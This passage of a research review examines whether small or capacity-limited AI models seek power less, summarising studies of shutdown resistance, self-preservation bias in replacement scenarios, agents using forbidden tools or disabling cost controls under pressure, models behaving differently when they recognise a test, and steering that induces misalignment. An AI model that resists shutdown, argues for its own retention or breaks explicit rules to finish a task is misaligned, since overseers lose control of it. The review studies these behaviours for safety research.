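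Even if a restriction makes an agent let people switch it off in every test, the agent will be deployed in a setting that differs at least slightly from the tests. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, investigate whether such an agent remains safe. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave once it enters them.

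Their first theorem concerns agents that come close to maximising a known reward. It uses a bisimulation metric to measure how similar two environments are. Under this metric, two states are close if each action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Suppose that in one environment, every policy whose value is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy whose value is within ε/2 of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided no other state closely resembles a safe one.

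"Best possible" here means best among all policies, including those that a restricted design leaves out. If a restriction is so severe that every remaining policy falls short of this by more than ε/2, the theorem does not apply and the system needs a different guarantee, even if the original environment was safe.

Gunter and colleagues show that the proviso about similar states is necessary. They add a state identical to shutdown except that one action earns a tiny reward δ and has a probability δ of returning the agent to ordinary activity. They then redirect every transition from shutdown to this new state. The smaller δ is, the more closely the new environment resembles the old one, but nearly optimal policies never reach a safe state. If δ is one in a thousand, the agent stays in the new state for an average of 1,000 steps before returning to ordinary activity. Gunter and colleagues call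 this "playing dead" and compare it to the behaviour of digital organisms in evolution experiments. The comparison goes a little too far, because their construction removes every route to real shutdown, so the agent cannot choose it.

Their second theorem applies to a single fixed policy, whatever its goal, and is meant to suit language models. A state consists of the numbers that one of the model's layers computes from its input, plus facts about the world that the model cannot see. An action is a piece of text the model can produce. Because a language model gives almost any output some small probability, the theorem deals with the probability of eventually reaching a safe state rather than requiring certainty.

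The distance between two environments in this theorem is

½ × |S| × b × (total shift in the states) + (total change in the transition probabilities)

where |S| is the number of states and b is an upper limit on how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as its input changes. For small enough changes, the probability of reaching safety falls by less than this distance multiplied by

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

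Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the unsafe states from which the agent can still reach safety. It is roughly the share of probability that stays among those states from one step to the next. With one safe state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability of reaching safety by less than 11 percentage points. With λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and the limit for the same size of change is above 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for agents that run for a long time before shutting down.

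Restricting the class to policies that respond gradually to changes in their input would help. It makes b small, so the same shift in the states adds less to the distance. Small changes to the policy itself should be manageable in the same way, because the proof uses the transition probabilities that the policy and the environment produce together.

Both theorems use a narrow definition of safety, under which an agent that resists shutdown for a while but shuts down later still counts as safe. Gunter and colleagues also point out that giving every action a 1 in N chance of leading to shutdown makes any environment safe by this definition, though few people would consider that an adequate precaution.

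They also warn that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful in practice, and that the problem gets harder as language models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two are further apart, and the distance in the theorem grows. But developers can measure those representations directly, so they could at least tell when this is happening.

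## Does a policy with few parameters or little capacity lack the incentive?

Engineers can limit a learning system's capacity in several ways that people often confuse. They can let training adjust only a few parameters, use a small network that can compute only simple functions of what the system observes, or use a weak learning algorithm that may miss good policies the network could express. A system can have one of these limits without the others. Researchers have trained just 13 parameters in a model with more than seven billion, and a weak algorithm can train a large network for a long time without finding a policy that would fit in a small table.

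None of these limits changes the objective. If the delivery robot earns a point per parcel, shutting the door on the attendant would raise its reward no matter how small its network is. The limits affect whether the policy class contains a policy that shuts the door at the right moment, and whether training finds it.

### A robot with one adjustable bit

Suppose a robot's policy is a single bit, set to either "continue" or "stop", so the robot acts the same way in every situation. In 90 per cent of cases it is running normally, and in the other 10 per cent it has received a stop signal. It earns one point for continuing when running normally and one point for stopping after a signal.

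| Policy | Points in normal running | Points after a stop signal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always stop | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Continue normally, stop on the signal | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The best policy in the table must distinguish the two cases, so the class does not contain it, and training settles on "always continue". Choosing at random does not help, because a robot that continues with probability p scores 0.1 + 0.8p, which is highest when p is 1. The restriction makes the robot ignore the stop signal even though it has no incentive to resist, since obeying the signal would raise its score from 0.9 to 1. The designers could make obedience worth more than nine points, but then "always stop" would score highest and the robot would do no work.

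Unlike the one-bit policy, the delivery robot without a camera let people switch it off, because the action it needed only at rare moments was shutting the door. In the one-bit case, the rarely needed action is obeying. Making a policy less responsive to its situation tends to remove behaviour that is needed only rarely, which can include compliance as well as resistance.

A softer limit has a similar effect. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes an agent for the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how much its choice of action depends on the state. In the stop-signal example, a constant policy uses 0 bits and perfect obedience uses about 0.47 bits. If the penalty exceeds about 0.32 points per bit, the best policy is again to always continue. At 0.2 points per bit, nearly all of the best policy's errors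 occur on the rare stop signals. It ignores about 28 per cent of them but stops needlessly in only about 0.25 per cent of normal cases.

### Weak exploration in Montezuma's Revenge

A weak learning algorithm can keep an agent from seeking power even when its network is large. For example, Turner and Tadepalli infer that DQN never leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, because it scored zero in published experiments. An agent with that score has not picked up the key it needs to open a door to the other items, so it received no reward in training, and would still have received none if the designers had valued the items differently.

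"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" predicts that new item rewards would redirect Go-Explore because it explores widely, but does not test this by training it on different rewards.

DQN's failure has little to do with having few parameters. It trains a deep neural network, and the same design learned to play many other Atari games well. The goals in this example, by contrast, have only four adjustable weights, one each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for any four different positive weights, an agent able to maximise such a goal leaves the first room under at least three quarters of the ways to assign those weights to the items.

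They also analyse a learner that stores only five numbers, its estimates of the rewards for five possible actions. On each trial it usually takes the action that looks best, but with probability ε it explores. After T trials, the probability that it has learned to choose the best action is at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

With ε = 0.1, this lower limit is 22 per cent after 10 trials and 92 per cent after 100. The learner has five numbers throughout, and after enough trials it chooses whichever action the designers reward most. Any safety that comes from weak exploration can therefore disappear when someone trains for longer or switches to a better algorithm, even without changing the network or the reward.

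### Larger networks and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment on capacity in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on a proxy reward, a flawed stand-in for what the designers wanted, and then scored them on the true reward. The tasks were simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Depending on the task, the largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

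In one task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were already on the motorway and they no longer had to slow down. But it made the average journey longer, because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

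Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards. Under five of them, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of these five, the agent switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour at some network size, which they call a phase transition. Results from networks below that size were little help in predicting what larger ones would do.

They also varied other kinds of capacity:

- Action resolution: in traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward.
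- Training time: in *Riverraid*, the two rewards at first rose together, but further training on a proxy that undervalued smooth flying lowered the true reward.
- Observation: in the epidemic, more testing gave the agent better information. The proxy reward hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

Larger networks sometimes did better. In another version of *Riverraid*, the agent earned reward for surviving a long time while shooting as little as possible. Agents with more parameters flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game, which was the true reward.

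The small motorway networks had the same incentive as the large ones, since blocking the slip road would have raised their proxy reward too. They were safer because training had not given them that policy. Pan and colleagues group network size, training time, action resolution and observation quality as "optimization power", so their results don't show why the small networks didn't learn it. Holding a car still is simple, and a small network might have been able to express that policy even though training did not find it. None of the nine tasks involves staying switched on or gathering resources, so the experiments are evidence about how agents exploit flawed rewards in general, of which seeking power would be one special case.

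Growing a network gradually and stopping when its behaviour changes requires a reliable way to detect the change. Pan and colleagues built three simple detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one from a small or medium-sized network. Each scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, on a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent.

### Training 13 numbers in a large model

Pan and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch. Developers of language models usually start from a large trained model, and many freeze its weights and train a small addition. The standard method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. At rank 1, the addition responds to a single pattern in the layer's input and pushes the output along a single direction. Even at rank 1, applying LoRA throughout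 a model with eight billion parameters means training about three million numbers.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. Its update is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and describe the directions that W amplifies most. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many layers can share these numbers, so adjusting a single number can alter the whole network.

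Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95 per cent. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2 per cent.

The training method mattered a great deal. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to copy worked solutions, it solved only 83 per cent of the school problems using 13 trainable parameters, and 84 per cent using 120. They suggest that copying forces the model to absorb every detail of a solution, whether or not it helps. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and over many attempts the features that lead to correct answers are consistently rewarded while the effects of the others average out.

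They also suggest that so few numbers could be enough because the model may already have the knowledge to solve the problems and only need to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Some of their other results fit this theory. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five, perhaps because Qwen's training had included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

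### How a few numbers steer a frozen network

The one-bit robot and the 13-number model are restricted in different ways. The robot's policy cannot depend on its situation. Each setting of the 13 numbers gives a complete network with billions of weights, which can respond to its input in as much detail as before. Having only 13 numbers to adjust limits which networks training can select.

Suppose the delivery robot has a large frozen network that already contains two behaviours, "always deliver" and "deliver, but shut the door when the attendant comes". Training sets only a one-bit switch between them, so the class contains just two policies. The first is worth 5.3 and the second 9, so training for parcels selects the one that shuts the door. A network with a billion trainable weights but no camera could not learn to shut the door when the attendant comes, because it could not see the attendant.

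Most goals can also favour staying on when the class has few policies. Four trained bits allow up to 16 policies. If one of them leads to shutdown and the other 15 each lead to a different outcome, the probability that a goal favours staying on is again k/(k + 1), here 15/16.

A single number can strongly affect which action a network chooses by scaling a vector added to its activations. Suppose a layer produces activations h, and the network gives an action the score w·h, a weighted sum of those activations. Adding α times a fixed direction d to h changes the score by α(w·d). If w·d is 5, raising α from 0 to 1 multiplies the action's odds by e⁵, or about 150, as long as the other scores stay the same. In a deep network, later layers combine the added vector with the other activations, so the same addition can have different effects on different inputs.

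Researchers call such an added direction a steering vector. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), many in the field think steering vectors amplify computations the model already performs. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that training only steering vectors on a frozen image-generation model produced larger gains than two versions tuned by reinforcement learning had achieved, one to draw legible text and the other to make pictures that people prefer.

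*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a striking example with one adjustable number. The experiment pushed a language model's activations along a direction associated with harmful answers, and compared this with a random push of the same size:

| Size of push | Misaligned answers, harmful direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
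| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0% |

At 0.30, 98 per cent of the answers were still coherent, but at 0.50 the harmful direction made nearly all of them incoherent. The random pushes show that the number's effect comes from the direction it controls, which the model had before tuning. A few trained numbers are unlikely to create a policy for resisting shutdown in a frozen model, but they may be enough to bring out one it already contains.

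### A guarantee from few trained numbers

Training few numbers does have one provable benefit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees about performance on new problems, which become useful only when the trained update is extremely small. A simpler counting argument gives the idea. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, so training can select at most 2²⁰⁸ policies. With N training problems, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that no policy in this class does worse on new problems than on the training problems by more than

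√((208 × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

For 7,500 training problems, this is about 10 percentage points. With 100,000 trained parameters, the same formula gives more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

The argument assumes that new problems come from the same source as the training problems, and that nobody used those training problems to build the frozen model. The guarantee also covers only the average score. A policy could meet the bound on mathematics problems and still resist a stop signal that never appeared in training. If stop signals appeared in one training case in a hundred, a policy that ignored all of them would lower its average score by at most one point out of a hundred.

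### Small updates that cause broad misalignment

Training few parameters can also make a model's behaviour worse. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this by training a single rank-1 adapter for a frozen 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) produces the effect without changing the target model's weights. It averages the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same prompts, then adds this average back as a steering vector.

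*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that general misalignment is a more stable and more efficient solution than misalignment confined to the training task, although models can learn either. When training adjusts only a few parameters, the more efficient solution may be the only one the model can learn.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how the rate of misaligned answers depends on rank. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and had another language model judge the answers. The share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned was 10.4 per cent at rank 1, 7.4 per cent at rank 8, 5.1 per cent at rank 32, 1.3 per cent at rank 64, and about 0.3 per cent when they trained every weight.

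Their explanation is that the model already contains a "misalignment persona", a direction in its activations associated with many kinds of harmful answers. Strengthening this direction makes insecure code somewhat more likely and requires very few trained parameters. With more parameters, training can build a separate mechanism for insecure code and leave the persona unchanged. The activations support this account. Training at rank 1 moved them towards the persona direction, training at higher ranks moved them less far towards it, and full training moved them slightly away.

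Drake and Eberstadt found no peak at low ranks, however, in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Full training on openly harmful medical advice made about 22 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, so training more parameters does not always prevent misalignment. A post from the research organisation FAR.AI, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), had proposed a similar explanation, but its tests from rank 2 to rank 512 found the peak at around rank 50. The post also describes the results as noisy and inconsistent from one question to another, and reports significant misalignment even at high ranks, which the explanation does not predict.

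Another reason for caution is that differences between ranks might depend on details of the data, such as the length of the answers. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist further harmful training. However, the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

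These experiments measure how models answer questions. Some of the answers express hostility to humanity, but the models had no opportunity to gain resources or avoid being switched off, and nobody tested whether either would have served a goal. The results are therefore indirect evidence about the models' dispositions, and don't show whether the models had an incentive to seek power. A model whose original weights are frozen keeps most of its abilities, and a very small update can change how it tends to behave in situations far from its training.

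## Do small language models show less power-seeking than large ones?

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train language models of several sizes on the same data by the same method, then give each a task it could do better by staying switched on or gaining resources. Most published studies instead compare finished products, which differ in more than size. They also mostly measure disposition, meaning what a model says or does when a test gives it a chance to seek power. Few check whether power would have helped the model do its task.

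### Stated wishes for survival and resources

In an early comparison, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of test questions, then put these to models of different sizes. Larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and to preserve their goals. Models with more training on human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, more often expressed a desire to avoid shutdown.

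These answers had no consequences, so they are weak evidence about what the models would do. A larger model has also learned more from what people have written about machines that want to survive, and may just be better at giving the expected answer. Later safety training pushes answers the other way. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, argue that it teaches models to deny any wish to survive, whatever they would do.

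The same model's answers can also change with how long it reasons. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports an experiment that gave newer models the survival questions from 2022 and varied how long they reasoned before answering. With more reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became more likely to express preferences about its continued existence and used more emotional language, though it often questioned whether such a preference was real. No other model got consistently worse on these questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 improved with more reasoning, and most models hardly changed on the safety tests.

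### Comparisons within a family of models

Migliarini and colleagues look for inconsistent advice instead of asking models about their goals. In each of 1,000 invented scenarios, a company is deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points better on standard tests. The model gives advice twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. If it recommends keeping the current system in the first role and installing the new one in the second, the scenario counts towards its self-preservation rate. Advice based only on the scores would give a rate of 0, and random advice would give 25 per cent. Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent.

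*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models break an explicit rule under pressure. Each of its 979 workplace scenarios offers two tools for the same job. The permitted tool always returns an error. The other one works, but the instructions forbid it and describe the harm it would do. The model then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior staff, about topics such as deadlines, money or its own replacement. The model's score is the share of runs in which it ever uses the forbidden tool.

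Both studies include smaller and larger models from the same developer. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Measure | Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Llama (Meta) | 8B: 66.2% | 70B: 28.5% |
| Self-preservation | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 20B: 54.8% | 120B: 51.5% |
| Self-preservation | Qwen3 with reasoning (Alibaba) | 8B: 41.6% | 30B: 33.2% |
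| Self-preservation | Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Flash-Lite: 42.1% | Flash: 26.7% |
| Self-preservation | Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Haiku: 13.8% | Sonnet: 3.5% |
| Self-preservation | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nano: 28.5% | Mini: 46.2% |
| Forbidden tool | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B: 66.5% | 70B: 55.4% |
| Forbidden tool | o3 (OpenAI) | o3-mini: 33.2% | o3: 10.5% |
| Forbidden tool | Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Flash: 68.0% | Pro: 79.0% |

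The smaller model has the higher rate in seven of the nine pairs, the reverse of the 2022 pattern. For gpt-oss and Qwen3, the gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Size is also uncertain in several rows. The developers of the Gemini, Claude, GPT-5 and o3 models do not publish parameter counts, so their order here follows the companies' marketing. The 30B Qwen3 model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word or part of a word, fewer than the 8B model uses.

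Self-proliferation, one of the four areas in PropensityBench, is close to power-seeking. It covers acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and resisting interference. The same pattern appears there. The smaller model scored higher in the Llama pair (70.7 per cent against 56.3) and the OpenAI pair (40.8 for o3-mini against 8.8 for o3), but lower in the Gemini pair (81.8 for Flash against 90.5 for Pro).

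Across all twelve of their models, Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between the forbidden-tool score and general ability, as measured by people's votes on chatbot answers. They conclude that the two are largely unrelated. But with twelve models, only a correlation above about 0.58 would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

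Each test also has a weakness that makes a low score harder to interpret. In PropensityBench, no model can finish the job without breaking the rule, so a model can do well by giving up early. GPT-4o, for example, gave up at about half of the pressure levels. In the replacement test, the prompt casts the model as one of the two systems, and it may argue for that system only because it was assigned the role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5 per cent, but in about 24 per cent of scenarios it argued against its own side in both roles. When Migliarini and colleagues used real products and published scores, it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including weaker ones. They suspect its safety training went too far.

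### Training, comprehension and awareness of being tested

Large and small models from one developer often differ in training as well as size. The Llama models in the replacement test come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3. Among the GPT-5 models, Mini reasoned before answering and Nano did not. Self-preservation rates can also differ more between successive versions of a single product than between most of the pairs above. The rate was 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2.

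Differences in reasoning can reverse a comparison between small and large models. Migliarini and colleagues measured a rate of 85.6 per cent for the 8B Qwen3 model with reasoning off and 41.6 per cent with it on. The 30B model had a rate of 76.6 per cent in the version without reasoning and 33.2 per cent in the version with it. Comparing the small model with reasoning to the large one without it would make small models look much safer, and the opposite pairing would do the same for large models. For gpt-oss-20b, raising the reasoning effort from low to high lowered the rate from 69.8 to 37.9 per cent, a far bigger change than moving to the 120B model.

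A small model may also get a low score because it misinterprets the question. Migliarini and colleagues found that some small models, such as a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, often failed to interpret "your model" as referring to themselves. They compared the two systems as an outsider would, so they appeared unbiased. The main results exclude such models. This is reasonable for measuring self-preservation, but it removes some of the lowest-scoring small models and so makes small models in general look more biased.

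Reducing the precision of a model's weights had a similar effect. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 4 bits each lowered its rate from 66.2 to 42.2 per cent, whereas 8-bit storage barely changed it. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that the compressed model could no longer keep inventing reasons for the company to retain it, such as the cost of switching. If they are right, the compression damaged an ability the behaviour depended on without changing the objective.

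More capable models may instead score well because they recognise the test. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered the rate of the 30B Qwen3 model with reasoning from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent, but hardly changed the rate of the version without reasoning. Gunter and colleagues' theorem on language models has the same problem.

Migliarini and colleagues tried to measure this effect by suppressing a direction in the models' activations associated with awareness of being tested. If awareness had been hiding self-preservation, the self-preservation rates should have risen. In one model the rate stayed at about 56 per cent, and in the 30B Qwen3 model it fell. This is some evidence against hidden self-preservation in those two models, although the Qwen3 results varied widely between runs. The method needs access to a model's internals, so they could not apply it to Claude Haiku 4.5. That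 model had a low self-preservation rate and mentioned conflicts of interest or its own bias in 43 per cent of its outputs. It may have recognised the bias and corrected it, or recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour.

### Agents with a useful shortcut

None of the results so far establishes that the models acted as they did because power was useful. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes an experiment that bears directly on this. Its agents work at a computer terminal on seven tasks, such as saving a training run before a cost-control program ends it, or preventing a budget shortfall. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling the cost controls or taking credits from another team. The researchers ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program detected most of the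 shortcuts by checking the state of the computer afterwards, without relying on what the agent said about its motives.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. In the ordinary version of the tasks, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. This rose to 37 when the researchers blocked the official procedure. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. In two other versions, the instructions permitted the shortcut. Agents took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task, but in only about one when it was useless. Permission was the same in both versions, so this difference is good evidence that usefulness influenced the agents.

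In this experiment, how often a model took the shortcut depended far more on its developer than on its size. Google's Gemini 3 Flash took it in 29 of 168 runs, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 28 of 168. The other eight models together took it in 29 of 1,344 runs, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

A small follow-up did find a difference between the two Gemini models. It used the three tasks with the most shortcuts, again with the official procedure blocked. Pro took the shortcut in 7 of 9 runs and Flash in 6 of 9. The researchers tried three remedies separately: a general reminder of the rules, a specific statement of what was forbidden, and an approved way to report that the job was stuck. Pro's count fell to 0, 1 and 1 respectively, while Flash's fell only to 4, 3 and 3. The larger model may therefore have been better at following a clear rule, though nine runs per condition are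 too few to be sure.

The experiment has other limits. Three of the seven tasks account for 73 of the 86 shortcuts, and some shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for the next shift, have little to do with power. A later review of the recordings by other language models found that three of the 86 were probably not shortcuts. In most of the rest, the agent tried the official procedure first and took the shortcut only when that stalled. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no clear sign of long-range planning against the user.

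### Following one model through its training

If training matters as much as these comparisons suggest, it helps to hold size fixed and follow one model through training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using a test called InstrumentalEval. Yufei He and colleagues created the test in 2025 to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A second model judges whether each written response contains instrumental reasoning, and the score is the share of responses that do.

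Alparslan and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. Its later training had three stages. First it learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to prefer the better of two answers (direct preference optimisation). In the third stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The study covers 16 saved copies, including these eight:

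| Point in training | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

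Most of the early rise happened during preference optimisation, before reinforcement learning began, although the abstract describes both the rise and the later fall as happening during reinforcement learning. The peak at step 200 may be partly chance, because the rates at the nearest tested steps, 175 and 275, were lower, at 34.2 and 38.2 per cent. The later fall is better supported, because 13 tasks changed from a positive score to a negative one between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, and only 3 changed the other way. The p-values differ between the abstract and the main text, but all are below 0.05.

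The exact height of the peak means little because the judging is weak. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model score the same responses, and the two judges agreed on 68.75 per cent of them on average. Agreement was lowest at step 200, at 55.3 per cent, and highest for the final model, at 88.2 per cent. If both judges gave positive scores equally often, chance alone would produce agreement of about 50 per cent at step 200 and 79 per cent for the final model.

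They also checked whether alarming language in the prompts could explain the trend. They labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and removed the pattern in the scores that best predicted this label. The average score stayed the same to three decimal places for every copy of the model. This would happen automatically if they had subtracted the averages first, so the check may add little. They also capped each response at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which could be a problem because reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason at greater length. If it did so here, the later copies may have run out of space before describing any plan.

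The larger OLMo-3 model, with 32 billion parameters, went through the same kind of training. Its rate fell from 35.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4 per cent at the end, compared with 25.0 and 11.8 per cent for the 7B model. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a clean comparison of sizes, but its evidence for a lower rate in the smaller model is thin. In the final models, 13 tasks got a positive score only from the 32B model and 5 only from the 7B model. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. Alparslan and colleagues also did not test any intermediate copies of the larger model.

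They suggest that the fall is related to what the reward covers. A program that checks a mathematical answer gives a model little incentive to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Training with this reward may therefore make responses about such plans rarer while leaving the model able to produce them. The test cannot distinguish a model that has lost the tendency from one that has stopped writing about it.

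### Do larger models fail more coherently?

An agent that seeks power has to keep working towards the same end over many steps. A model might have a bad aim and still do little harm if its actions are inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether consistency grows with size. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that recurs each time the model attempts the same question, and variance is error that changes between attempts. Incoherence here is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors follow no pattern scores 1.

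Hägele and colleagues usually sampled at least 30 answers per question, on tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety. To study size, they used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. All the models became less coherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

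Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.05 and 0.10. Incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent, even though the variance halves. The large model would also be better at carrying out a long plan, whether good or bad.

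Hägele and colleagues' tests also had correct answers that matched what the designers wanted. They acknowledge that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. Pan and colleagues' larger traffic networks had this problem.

### Shutdown resistance and ambiguous instructions

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI agents, reports the results that look worst for capable models. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, with a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a model learned that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. It counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per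 cent of the time.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation than self-preservation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's set-up and found that it was trying to finish the problems, which it took to be its main goal. When they wrote in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting shutdown.

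Clearer instructions have not worked equally well on every model. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 with one. Palisade later strengthened the instruction so that it overrode all others. Resistance then fell in most models, but Grok 4 still resisted about 90 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models may well be evidence against widespread resistance. It also points out that resisting did no significant harm in this task, so the results are little evidence of how models would act if resisting were significantly harmful.

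The two explanations overlap. A model that blocks a shutdown script to finish its problems is doing what Omohundro's chess robot would do, since both would fail at their task if switched off. In that narrow sense, the experiment supports instrumental convergence. It does not show that the models care about surviving beyond the current task, and the effect of a clear instruction is evidence against this for most of them. A system can keep running without any incentive to resist shutdown, as the one-bit robot did when it ignored its stop signal.

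The link with capability is also hard to interpret. A weaker model may leave the script alone because it misses the warning or can't find a way to interfere. According to Chin, Palisade suspects that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding teaches models to get around obstacles. If so, training could explain the difference as well as size could. The OLMo-3 results seem to conflict with this, because the rate fell during such training. But OLMo-3 only described what it would do, whereas Palisade's models could edit a real script.

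### Low risk because of limited capability

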